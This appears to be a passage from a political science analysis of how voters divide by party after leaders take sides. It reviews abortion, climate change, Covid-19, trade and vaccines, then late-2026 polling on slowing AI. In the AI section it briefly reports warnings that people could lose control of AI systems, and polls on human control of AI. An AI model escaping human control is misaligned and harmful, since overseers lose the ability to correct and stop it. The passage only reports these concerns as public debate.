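Adams suspected that the gap had opened because people changed party. Among opponents of abortion, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 35 percentage points in 1972, but by 1992 Republicans outnumbered Democrats by 18. Among firm supporters of abortion rights, the Democrats' lead hardly changed. He also pointed out that overall support for legal abortion had stayed almost constant for twenty years, which suggested that few people were changing their minds. But overall support could also have stayed constant if Democrats and Republicans had changed their minds in opposite directions.

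Panel data are more informative. Killian and Wilcox (2008), in *Do Abortion Attitudes Lead to Party Switching?*, used interviews from 1982 and 1997 with the same Americans, all born in the late 1940s. They estimated how likely a typical weak partisan was to end up in the other party:

| | Agreed with own party on abortion | Disagreed with own party on abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat who became a Republican | 5.7% | 12.2% |
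| Republican who became a Democrat | 3.3% | 10.2% |

Disagreement with the party over abortion doubled or tripled the chance of leaving it, but about nine in ten of those who disagreed stayed. General ideology mattered more. An otherwise typical Democrat in the study who was conservative instead of liberal had a 19.2% chance of becoming a Republican, and one who also opposed abortion had a 33.8% chance.

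These rates would produce only a modest party gap by themselves. If 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans each started evenly divided on abortion and left their parties at the rates in the table, then after fifteen years about 53% of the Democrats and 47% of the Republicans would favour abortion rights. That gap of nearly 7 points is about half the gap the General Social Survey recorded around 2000. The comparison is loose, because the rates come from one generation and one type of partisan. The rest of the gap would have come from people who changed their view of abortion, people who left over related issues, and new voters replacing old ones.

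In shorter panels from 1990 to 2004, Killian and Wilcox found that opponents of abortion left the Democrats, but found less evidence that supporters of abortion rights left the Republicans. Those supporters may have felt less need to leave while *Roe* protected abortion rights. Panels this short would also miss much of the effect.

Erikson (2024), in *Abortion Opinion and Partisan Choice*, reanalyzed the 1982–1997 interviews and found that among voters engaged with ideology, especially women, views on abortion changed party loyalty more often than party loyalty changed views on abortion. Gould and Klor (2019), in *Party Hacks and True Believers*, found that people whose views on abortion in 1982 had led them to switch parties by 1996 then adopted more of their new party's other social and economic views. But all three studies rely on the same generation of Americans, so their agreement is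 weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate surveys.

People's views on abortion are also unusually hard to change. *Abortion Policy Preferences are Structured, Stable, and Consequential* (Hernandez, Lockhart and colleagues, 2025) describes them as coherent and durable. In a panel study from 1972 to 1976 that Adams cites, only opinions on legalizing marijuana were more stable.

### Climate change

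In the late 1990s, roughly half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun, and the two parties were within about 5 points of each other. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans, a gap of about 34 points.

It is hard to date the split between party leaders over global warming. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. That autumn President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore campaigned for action on warming ahead of treaty talks in Kyoto, and their critics responded. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed the public before and after this debate for *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate about Global Warming on American Public Opinion* (2000). The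 gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans in belief that warming was happening grew from about 5 points to about 18 within months, almost entirely because strong Democrats became more convinced.

President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto treaty in 2001, but Republicans did not unite behind him. John McCain, the party's presidential candidate in 2008, supported a limit on greenhouse gas emissions with tradable permits. The two parties' positions became clear only in 2009, when all but eight House Republicans voted against a bill to create such a system.

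Michael Tesler's *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (2017) provides the best evidence that politicians and the news media caused the division among voters. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, conservatives who followed politics closely were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. If conservatives doubted climate change simply because it threatened their values, these conservatives should have doubted it from the beginning. Exposure to news later became perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' scepticism. The United States was the only country in Tesler's comparison where interest in politics went with both more scepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals.

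In the same study, Tesler compared global warming with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject a scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news were no more likely than others to doubt evolution. In a survey experiment, Tesler found evidence that Americans would be less sceptical of man-made warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that growing agreement in Congress about evolution would not reduce doubts about it. Many people learn what to think about evolution from their church or family, so politicians may have little influence on their views.

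Republican voters could have become sceptical about climate change by copying Republican politicians or by reacting against Democratic ones. *Party Cues in the News* (2020), by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, compares party cues in decades of news coverage with trends in opinion, and also reports a survey experiment. They conclude that reaction against Democrats played a large part. Democratic politicians appeared in the coverage more often than Republican sceptics did, so a Republican who followed the news mostly learned that Democrats cared about the issue.

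This doesn't contradict Tesler's experiment, since people can respond to both parties. But it makes the starting date less certain, because opinion can begin to divide as soon as one party's leaders take up an issue loudly, even if the other party's leaders are divided or quiet. Democrats in Congress also spoke about climate change more at some times than at others. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of floor speeches from 1996 to 2015, describes attention to the issue in Congress as rising and falling with news stories and outside events.

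Most of the partisan division over climate change came before 2016. In March 2026, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans told Pew that human activity was causing climate change, a gap of 54 points. That gap has been at least 46 points in every survey since 2016, according to *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) by the National Center for Science Education, an American non-profit. The gap on whether the federal government is doing too little about climate change was 56 points in 2026 and has been at least 51 points since Pew first asked in 2018 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Once nearly all Democrats and few Republicans hold a view, the gap has little room left to grow.

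In Gallup's March 2026 poll, 44% of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming, even though the parties had divided over it. That was among the highest figures since 1989 and well above the low of 25% in 2011. Democrats and independents account for the increase since 2017, while Republicans have become less worried.

### Covid-19

Almost nobody had heard of Covid-19 before January 2020. In a Pew survey on 10–16 March, 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans said the outbreak was a major threat to the health of the US population. This 26-point gap opened within about ten weeks of the first reports from China.

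Members of Congress did not take openly opposite sides in those weeks. For *Elusive Consensus* (2020), Jon Green and colleagues analysed about 30,000 tweets that members sent between mid-January and the end of March. Democrats wrote about the virus more often and stressed the dangers to public health and to workers. Republicans wrote more about China and about businesses. Polarization, measured by how well a computer could guess a member's party from the text of a tweet, peaked in mid-February. Yet on 25 March the Senate passed a huge relief package by 96 votes to 0.

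Trump's message was much plainer. He repeatedly said the virus was under control, and at a rally on 28 February he called the Democrats' attacks on his handling of it their "new hoax". Republicans who heard only this message had a clear reason to worry less, regardless of what Republican senators were writing about supply chains.

Shana Gadarian, Sara Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans on 20–23 March 2020 for *Partisanship, Health Behavior, and Policy Attitudes in the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). Party predicted people's behaviour, worries and policy preferences more consistently than anything else the survey measured. Republicans were less worried and less likely to follow official health advice, such as washing their hands more often. But they were more likely to support restrictions on trade and travel across borders, in line with what Trump was proposing.

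A single survey can't show that leaders caused these differences. The first big outbreaks were in and around Seattle and New York, where most voters are Democrats, so some Democrats had more reason to be afraid. Voters in both parties grew more worried as people died, but the gap between them widened. By July, 85% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans saw a major threat, a difference of 39 points.

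### Free trade and Russia

Republican politicians had supported free trade for decades when Trump began his campaign for president in June 2015. That month, 190 House Republicans and only 28 Democrats voted to give President Obama the power to speed trade deals through Congress, but Trump called such deals a disaster.

In May 2015, a little over half of Republicans and slightly more Democrats told Pew that free trade agreements had been good for the country. By October 2016, only about three in ten Republicans said so. In April 2017, with Trump in office, 67% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans said so, a gap of 31 points, up from about 5 two years before.

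Changes in who belonged to the party can't explain much of this. For departures alone to cut support among 100 Republicans from 53% to 30%, about 33 of the 53 supporters of trade would have had to leave, and the Republican Party did not lose a third of its voters in 2016. Democrats' growing support for trade looks more like a reaction against Trump than loyalty to their own leaders, since Hillary Clinton, their candidate, also opposed the main trade agreement under discussion.

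Opinion of Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, changed in a similar way. Between 2015 and early 2017, the share of Republicans who viewed him favourably rose from 12% to 32% in Gallup's polls, while among Democrats it fell from about 15% to 10%. Trump had praised Putin throughout the campaign. Most other Republican leaders had not, and in July 2017 Congress passed new sanctions on Russia almost unanimously. These leaders' disagreement did not stop voters from following Trump, as in the experiments where Republicans in Congress contradicted him.

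Even so, about two-thirds of Republicans did not come to like Putin. Some Republicans also had a reason apart from Trump to see Russia as less of an enemy, because in 2016 WikiLeaks published emails that Russian hackers had stolen from Democrats.

### Trump and the Covid-19 vaccines

Trump could reasonably claim credit for the vaccines, since his administration had paid for much of their development. He was vaccinated in private in January 2021, recommended vaccination in a Fox News interview that March, and did so again at an Alabama rally in August, where part of the crowd booed him.

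His support had little visible effect on the party gap. In December 2020, before most people could get a vaccine, 86% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans told KFF, a health policy research organization, that they would probably or definitely get vaccinated. In October 2021, 90% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans said they had received at least one dose. The gap was 30 points in December 2020 and 29 in October 2021, although the first figure measures intentions and the second measures reported vaccinations.

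By the time Trump recommended vaccination, Republicans had spent a year hearing, partly from Trump himself, that experts and journalists were exaggerating the danger of Covid. Someone who thinks a disease is mild has little reason to accept a new vaccine against it. Joe Biden's administration was running the vaccination campaign, so its most vocal supporters were Democrats, and from September 2021 Biden tried to make vaccination compulsory for employees of large companies. Some conservative television hosts cast doubt on the vaccines night after night. Trump had lost the presidency and his Twitter account, and in Alabama he softened his advice by telling people they had their freedoms.

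The timing also makes the endorsement look weaker than it was. Republicans who were easy to persuade mostly got vaccinated in the spring, so those still unvaccinated in August were the firmest opponents. Two experiments found that Trump could move some of these people. In *Elite Party Cues Increase Vaccination Intentions among Republicans* (2021), Sophia Pink and colleagues showed unvaccinated Republicans a video of Trump's endorsement and found that their intention to get vaccinated was 5.7% higher than among people who saw a neutral video. In October 2021, Bradley Larsen and colleagues bought YouTube advertisements in 1,014 counties with a clip of Trump's recommendation. They estimate in *Counter-stereotypical Messaging and Partisan Cues* (2022) that the advertisements led to about 103 extra vaccinations per county, at a cost of less than a dollar per vaccination. The increase was small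 for a country with tens of millions of unvaccinated adults.

Democrats' views of a vaccine had changed quickly in 2020, before they became settled. In Gallup's polls, the share of Democrats willing to take one fell from nearly eight in ten in August to just over half in September. At the time, Trump was promising a vaccine around election day, and Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for vice president, said she would not take his word that it was safe. The share recovered after Biden won.

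### What the fast cases have in common

| Case | Were the leaders clear and united? | Prominence | Earlier opinions | Could people judge from their own lives? | One dominant leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Not until the late 1980s | High for decades | Firm | Partly, but mainly a moral question | No |
| Climate change | Republicans mixed until about 2009 | Low, with peaks | Loose | Hardly | No |
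| Danger of Covid-19 | Trump clear, Congress less so | Extremely high | None | Little at first, then more | Yes |
| Free trade | Republicans divided | High in the 2016 campaign | Loose | Hardly | Yes |
| Putin | Republicans divided | Moderate | Fairly loose | No | Yes |
| Vaccines, 2021 | Republicans mixed | Extremely high | Firm | Somewhat | Yes, but out of office |

Unity among a party's leaders seems to matter less than one might expect. Republicans in Congress disagreed with Trump on trade and Russia, but opinion still moved within two years. No one person dominated on abortion or climate change, so the party's position became obvious to voters only once enough politicians agreed. A congressional party that changes its position as members are replaced may need a decade to give voters as clear a cue as a president can give in one speech.

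A prominent issue does not always divide opinion quickly. Abortion was among the best-known issues in the country throughout the 1970s and 1980s, yet the party gap barely changed. When an issue is prominent, party leaders' positions reach even people who rarely follow politics, which probably explains why the gap on Covid-19 opened in weeks. But prominence also gives people time to form their own views, and they may then resist a position their leaders take later, as many Republicans did on vaccines.

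The firmness of voters' earlier opinions is the explanation that best fits how fast opinion divided in the six cases. The three fastest shifts were on subjects most people had thought about little or not at all. Voters resisted longest on abortion and vaccines, where many had already made up their minds. Climate change is the exception, because opinions on it were loosely held but divided slowly. The party cues on climate were also slow to become clear.

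The effect of personal experience is harder to assess. Deaths from Covid-19 made both parties' voters more worried but didn't close the gap between them, perhaps because most people knew of the deaths mainly from the news. Few people can tell from their own lives whether a trade agreement helped the country, so they have little basis for disagreeing with a leader about it.

### How far six cases can support a rule

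The table compares six cases on five conditions. Even yes-or-no conditions would allow 32 combinations, so many different rules would fit the same six cases. The conditions also occur together. All the fast cases had Trump as the dominant leader and happened after 2015, when the parties disliked each other more than in the 1980s and news reached people faster. The fast divisions could be due to Trump, to the period or to loosely held opinions, and these cases can't separate the three. Division over abortion sped up late, even though opinions were firm and Trump was hardly the source of Democrats' views, which suggests that the period made some difference.

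Short periods also exaggerate differences in speed. Researchers notice a two-year span because something dramatic happened in it, while a forty-year average includes the years when little changed. In the autumn of 1997, strong partisans moved apart on climate change at a rate that would have split them completely within a couple of years, but that rate didn't continue.

A more serious weakness is that scholars mostly write about issues that did divide the public by party. Edward Carmines and James Stimson, whose theory of "issue evolution" Adams was testing, thought the only issues that transform the parties are the few that last for years, cut across party lines and are easy to understand. Most issues are settled or forgotten before they can do that. If leaders disagreed on a hundred issues and the public divided on twenty, a researcher who studied only those twenty would learn how fast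 opinion divided on them, but nothing about the other eighty. Evolution and the busing of schoolchildren in the 1970s are among the few well-documented cases in which cues from leaders failed to sort voters by party or had nothing to do with their views.

The yearly rates in the table below are simple averages. The Covid-19 row leaves out the first 26 points of the party gap, which opened before Pew asked the question, and the vaccine row compares intentions with actions.

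| Issue and view | When leaders split | Gap before | Gap after | Time between | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion should be legal for any reason | From 1979 | −4 (1977) | about 37 (2021) | 44 years | 0.9 points |
| Calls self "pro-choice" | From 1979 | 16 (1995) | 64 (2026) | 31 years | 1.5 points |
| Effects of global warming have begun | 1997 to 2009, gradually | under 5 (late 1990s) | about 34 (2008) | about 10 years | about 3 points |
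| Free trade agreements are good for the US | From June 2015 | about 5 (May 2015) | 31 (April 2017) | 2 years | about 13 points |
| Favourable view of Putin | 2015 to 2016 | about 3 (2015) | −22 (2017) | 2 years | about 12 points |
| Covid-19 is a major threat to public health | February to March 2020 | 26 (March 2020) | 39 (July 2020) | 4 months | too short to average |
| Willing to be vaccinated, later vaccinated | Trump endorsed in March 2021 | 30 (December 2020) | 29 (October 2021) | 10 months | almost none |

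## What party leaders and voters say about slowing AI in late 2026

In the earlier cases, opinion divided fastest when one dominant leader took a clear side on a subject voters had hardly thought about. Trump took a side on slowing AI on 13 September 2026. Not all Republicans have joined him, and prominent Democrats have mostly asked for measures other than a pause.

### How Trump answered the AI companies

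On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow advances in AI capabilities. He warned that people could lose control of AI systems, or use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk said the same day that they agreed with these concerns, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

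Trump replied on Sunday from his golf resort in Ireland. He called the warnings exaggerated, blamed unnamed "negative forces", and said he wanted to keep the United States ahead of China. On Monday he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Chitwood, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*, 2026). By the end of the week he had called the warnings a "hoax" (ABC News, *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues*, 2026).

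The word "hoax" could matter more than the argument about China, because someone who believes the warnings are a hoax has no reason to fear AI. Trump also used the word early in the Covid-19 outbreak, when Democrats and Republicans were dividing over how dangerous the virus was.

That Sunday, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also opposed a moratorium because of China, and said he would like technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, but to stop pretending that they needed permission. Both men objected to the government imposing a slowdown, so a Republican voter could want the companies to slow down voluntarily without contradicting either of them.

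Trump has been less consistent about AI safeguards than about the speed of AI development. In May, White House officials said he was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI systems before release. In Ireland he said that "we can put guardrails" on AI, and the next day he said that he was the only guardrail it needed. By November he was backing voluntary safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even a Republican who followed all this closely might be sure that Trump opposes slowing AI but not know how much he cares about making it safe.

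### What other politicians have asked for

Several Republicans took different positions from Trump before the November midterm elections. The table lists some of these Republicans and, for comparison, a Democratic candidate. DeSantis's position comes from Mills and Curi (2026), *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, and the others come from ABC News.

| Politician | Position |
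|---|---|
| Mike Rogers, Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan | Slow AI development so that the government can catch up, and halt new data centers in the state for a year |
| Ron DeSantis, Republican governor of Florida | Let states regulate AI |
| Ken Paxton, Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas | Restrict how chatbots interact with minors |
| Jon Husted, Republican senator from Ohio | Make data centers pay for the utilities they use |
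| James Talarico, Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas | Set federal guardrails, limit job losses and tighten export controls on AI chips |

Rogers, a Republican, is the only one of the five who asked for slower development. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, didn't attack him for that. El-Sayed told voters that Rogers would do whatever Trump wanted, and cited Trump's statements on AI. In doing so, he also publicized Trump's position to people who might have missed it.

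These Republicans may not do much to weaken Trump's influence. In Agadjanian's experiment, Republican voters followed Trump about as readily when they read that Republicans in Congress disagreed with him. But candidates in close races have good reason to learn what voters want, so Rogers's position is some evidence that he expected a slowdown to be popular in Michigan, or at least not to lose him votes.

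Democrats talk about technology far more than they did at the start of 2026. Mills and Curi report an analysis commissioned by Reset Tech, a non-profit that campaigns for technology regulation. It covered nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases linked to 21 possible candidates for president in 2028, such as Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Between January and mid-October, mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the press releases. By then, only jobs and the economy came up more often in the releases.

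Much of this has little to do with the danger a pause is meant to address. The analysis covers technology in general, and the most common subjects were data centers and banning phones in schools. Democrats have also proposed transparency rules for AI models, "kill switches" and a resolution against government bailouts of AI companies. Neither Mills and Curi nor ABC News names a Democrat who wants to halt development of more capable models.

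Limits on data centers come closest to a policy of slowing AI. New York is the only state to have passed a moratorium on building them, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, called for a national one in December 2025. A national moratorium would slow AI by limiting computing power, but a company facing a ban in one state can build in another. People can also support either kind of moratorium because of electricity bills, without having a view on how fast AI should advance.

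Republican voters therefore have a clearer cue than Democratic voters. Trump plainly opposes slowing AI. Democratic leaders criticise AI companies and favour regulation, but have not given a clear party position on a pause. Democratic voters could still divide from Republicans by reacting against Trump, as they seem to have done on free trade.

### How far apart voters are

Majorities of both parties want caution, but the party gap ranges from 7 to 24 points depending on the question.

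| View | Poll and dates (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | YouGov, 9–11 May | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| Pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society | YouGov, 9–11 May | 59% | 46% | 13 points |
| Safety is the top priority for AI, not innovation | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, 18–21 September | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
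| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

The first two rows come from YouGov (2026), the third from *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, and the fourth from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The last row comes from the poll in which Labow reports the 22-point gap on pace. That poll included 2,140 adults, so the margin of error on the gap should be around 6 points, and the gap is too large to be due to chance.

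The gap between the parties is smallest on whether people care more about safety or innovation, because few voters of either party would tell a pollster that they care more about innovation. The gap is larger on whether the risks are "very serious" because that question measures how strongly people feel, and Democrats feel more strongly. Mills and Curi write that in the same September poll, most Americans across the political spectrum take the risks seriously, so this gap would probably shrink if it also counted people who call the risks somewhat serious.

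Some proposals are so popular that most Republicans must support them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of people support independent safety standards for AI companies. Pew finds that 43% of adults are Republicans or lean towards the party, so even if the other 14% were all in that group, about two-thirds of the group would still support the standards. The Quinnipiac poll also found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

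AP-NORC also asked what the government's priorities should be. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but differed on the environment and on competition with other countries. About eight in ten adults called human control highly important, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Trump's main argument against a slowdown therefore rests on a goal that the public ranks well below human control, though Republicans may rank it higher than Democrats do.

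Voters don't clearly trust either party more on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51% thought Democrats would handle it better and 46% Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a September poll by the *New York Times* and Siena. Later that month, AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. This distrust should weaken leaders' influence on voters' views about AI if voters follow leaders because they trust them, but it may make little difference if they follow out of loyalty to their group.

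### What Republicans would give up for caution

Republicans become much less cautious when a poll states the costs of a pause. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten, including majorities in every group, chose the careful approach. The question gave a benefit for each option but didn't say that being careful might mean falling behind.

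Later polls stated the downside of slowing AI more directly. Two of them reported results separately for supporters of Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement, who should be among the first to follow his cues.

| Date | Choice | Group | Cautious option | Faster option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Safety or innovation | Republicans | 73% | 18% |
| May | Safe, well-regulated AI even if China develops faster, or beating China even with fewer safeguards | MAGA Trump voters | 42% | 42% |
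| October | A pause, or continued development while Congress works on regulations | MAGA supporters | 27% | nearly 55% |

*Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) reports the May figures, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes the CNBC poll that produced the October ones. In May, 54% of Trump voters outside the MAGA movement put safety first even if China developed AI faster, 12 points more than MAGA voters. The October figure of 27% in favour of a pause therefore probably understates support among Republicans as a whole.

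MAGA voters split evenly before Trump spoke and sided with him two to one afterwards, but the questions in the last two rows are too different to show a trend. In May, the faster option came with fewer safeguards. In October, it came with a promise that Congress was working on regulations, which makes continuing sound responsible, and the cautious option was a complete halt. MAGA voters could have given both sets of answers without changing their views.

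The October question suggests how a debate over a pause might go, since many people who think AI is moving too fast would still prefer regulation to stopping. In a September Politico poll, 63% of all respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. According to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), Trump's voters were particularly likely to put staying ahead of other countries first.

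### Opposition to local data centers

Trump has fought harder over data centers than over slowing AI. In August he wrote that communities opposing them "want to be backwards and poor". Most of his supporters still don't welcome a data center nearby, so they haven't adopted all of his positions on AI.

In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), a survey of 1,000 people, 52% of Republicans opposed building an AI data center in their community and 18% supported it. Even among the strongest MAGA supporters, 42% opposed it and 25% supported it. CNBC's October poll had similar results for a data center within 10 miles of home, with 40% of MAGA supporters opposed and 29% in favour. Democrats were opposed by 80% to 4%.

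In the same CNBC poll, MAGA supporters sided with Trump on developing AI by about two to one but leaned against him on having a data center near home. People often object to large buildings nearby even when they want the country to have them, so this local opposition isn't purely resistance to Trump. The split also fits the earlier cases, which suggest that voters depend less on leaders when they can judge the consequences for themselves. People can easily picture noise, land use and electricity bills, but few can judge whether a pause on training AI models would make them safer.

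Most voters in both parties who have a view on data centers oppose them, but opposition still differs by party. Support for data centers was 24% among Republicans and people who lean Republican and 4% among Democrats, a party gap of minus 20 points.

### Whether Republicans know Trump's position

Lenz's work on learning implies that voters can't adopt a leader's position until they know what it is. *Trump and AI* asked people both what they prioritize and what they think Trump prioritizes. The interviews took place on 15 and 16 September, two to three days after his comments in Ireland.

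| What Trump prioritizes most in AI | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 63% | 60% | 42% |
| Safety | 3% | 9% | 28% |
| Not sure | 34% | 32% | 30% |

Only 42% of Republicans said innovation, although Trump had just dismissed the warnings and rejected a slowdown. Some of them may have guessed. If everyone who answered without knowing chose between the two at random, the 28% who said safety would be matched by another 28% who guessed innovation, leaving 14% who knew the answer.

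This estimate is probably too low. Only 3% of Democrats said Trump puts safety first, so most of the Republicans who said so were probably not guessing at random. Some may admire Trump and assume he shares their own preference for safety. Others may have got the idea from Trump, since he had just described a strong president as the only guardrail AI needs. The true share of Republicans who knew that he put innovation first is between 14% and 42%.

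Many Republicans were also unsure what to think of Trump's record on AI. In the same poll, 77% approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. Among those with an opinion, 69% approved, which is not far below his overall rating, so his AI approval was low mostly because many Republicans hadn't formed a view.

In Zaller's terms, many Republicans had not yet received the cue. Republicans' 73% support for putting safety first is weak evidence of whether they would resist Trump, because a large share of them didn't realize they disagreed with him.

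Some Republicans may have known Trump's position and not adopted it. Only 18% of Republicans put innovation first themselves, while 42% thought Trump did. Even if everyone in the 18% was also in the 42%, the other 24% of Republicans, more than half of those who thought Trump put innovation first, didn't do so themselves. A few days may have been too short for them to change their minds, though Danish voters changed theirs within weeks. Republicans may also see no conflict, because a person can want safety above all and trust Trump to decide how fast AI should go.

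These figures may be unreliable. The document doesn't name the pollster, the sample came from web panels, and the margin of error for Republicans would be about 5 points, assuming the sample included perhaps 350 of them. The question also asked about innovation and safety rather than a slowdown, and more Republicans may have known that Trump opposed a slowdown. The answers also don't show how many have learned his position since. Trump kept repeating it, and by November a Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported by EconoTimes, found that 56% of registered voters disapproved of his handling of AI and 26% approved. That leaves 18% with no opinion, compared with 29% in *Trump and AI*, but the two polls used different methods.

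### Opinion before and after mid-September

To find out whether Trump's comments changed Republicans' views, a pollster would need to have asked the same question in the same way before and after 13 September, and few polls come close to meeting that condition.

The most suggestive comparison is between two questions on the pace of AI, one asked by YouGov in May and the other by AP-NORC in late September. The share saying "too fast" went from 77% to 76% among Democrats and from 68% to 54% among Republicans. The party gap grew from 9 points to 22 because fewer Republicans said "too fast", which is what one would expect if they had begun to follow Trump.

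But the two organizations recruit people and word the question differently, and they may not count independents who lean towards a party in the same way. Such differences could explain the lower Republican figure only if they affected Republicans more than Democrats, because the Democratic figure hardly changed. For example, if the Republicans in AP-NORC's sample were more loyal to the party, its Republican figure might have been lower than YouGov's in May as well. Even if the change is real, it could have happened at any time over four and a half months.

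YouGov polled adult citizens on the risk of harm from AI in August, shortly before Trump's comments (Economist/YouGov, 2026), and registered voters in September, shortly after them. Registered voters tend to be older and follow politics more closely, so a difference between the two polls needn't mean that anyone changed their mind.

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports answers to the same question from two polls. In September, 42% of people viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. On 1–5 October, the figures were 46% and 45%. This change is surprising because it came just after the heads of AI companies had warned about AI. If each poll interviewed about 1,000 people, the change would be only slightly larger than chance could produce. Republicans viewed AI more favourably than average in October, but the overall figures don't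 show whether their views had changed more than Democrats' had.

The views of liberals and conservatives had begun to separate well before Trump replied to Amodei. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published by mid-September, compares answers from 2023 and 2026:

| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
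| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

The gap came from liberals becoming more worried, while conservatives barely changed. The early division over climate change in 1997 also came mainly from one side changing its views. Ideology and party now overlap heavily, though they aren't the same.

Pew's polls show an earlier stage of the same change. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they felt more concerned than excited about AI. Between 2023 and June 2025, the Republican figure fell by 9 points and the Democratic figure rose, which left them nearly level at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. By 2026, Democratic voters had therefore become more concerned about AI than Republican voters, although no party leader had taken a clear side on a pause.

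Trump's return to office in January 2025 may have contributed, since he embraced the AI industry, which gave Democrats a new reason to distrust it. That can't be the full explanation if Republicans' concern was already falling before then. People also had much more experience with AI by 2026, and liberals and conservatives may have used it or heard about it in different ways.

Too much happened in September 2026 to isolate the effect of Trump's words. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning days before Amodei's essay. The heads of competing AI companies then agreed in public that their products might be dangerous, which was news to voters of both parties. Candidates were also campaigning on AI and data centers for the midterms. Worry grew in Britain too, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which links its poll to that week's warnings.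 British voters have little reason to take cues from Republicans or Democrats, so at least some of the rise in American worry was probably unrelated to party.

Disapproval of Trump's record on AI had also begun to rise before he rejected a slowdown. In UMass Poll's surveys, the share who thought he had handled AI poorly grew from 50% in March to 57% in a poll published on 14 September, and most of the interviews for that poll must have come before the rejection. In October most voters wanted new regulations and thought that neither his administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

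### An AI policy with Trump's name on it

Polls taken after a leader speaks pick up the effects of other news as well as the leader's cue. Putting the cue in the question is a cleaner method. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) did something like this in May with 750 Republican voters. ARI, which campaigns for AI regulation, told them that Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI systems for national security risks before their release. Of these voters, 47% strongly supported the plan and 30% somewhat supported it.

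Everyone saw Trump's name, so this isn't an experiment. Republicans may well have liked the idea anyway, since 83% of them were very or somewhat concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit advanced AI.

The result shows that Republican voters will accept a government check on AI companies when Trump appears to approve of it and it has a national security purpose. If Republicans follow Trump in either direction on AI, as they did in Barber and Pope's experiment, he could turn his supporters towards stricter controls about as easily as against a pause.

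### How AI began to divide politicians

Politicians mostly didn't divide by party when AI came up earlier. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also examined four debates over AI laws that had passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

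Both the survey and the debates showed broad support across the parties, even for types of regulation that might have been controversial. This evidence may overstate the agreement. Only about 2% of legislators answered the survey, and those interested in AI were perhaps the most likely to answer. If the respondents had split evenly between the parties, the margin of error on the difference between them would have been about 17 points, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate party gap. The case studies cover only laws that passed, so they leave out bills that failed because the parties disagreed.

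Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new issue into a partisan one, and all four now apply to a pause:

- How people define the problem. Amodei described a technology that people might lose control of, while Trump described a race with China. Someone who accepts the first description has a reason to slow down, and someone who accepts the second has a reason to speed up.
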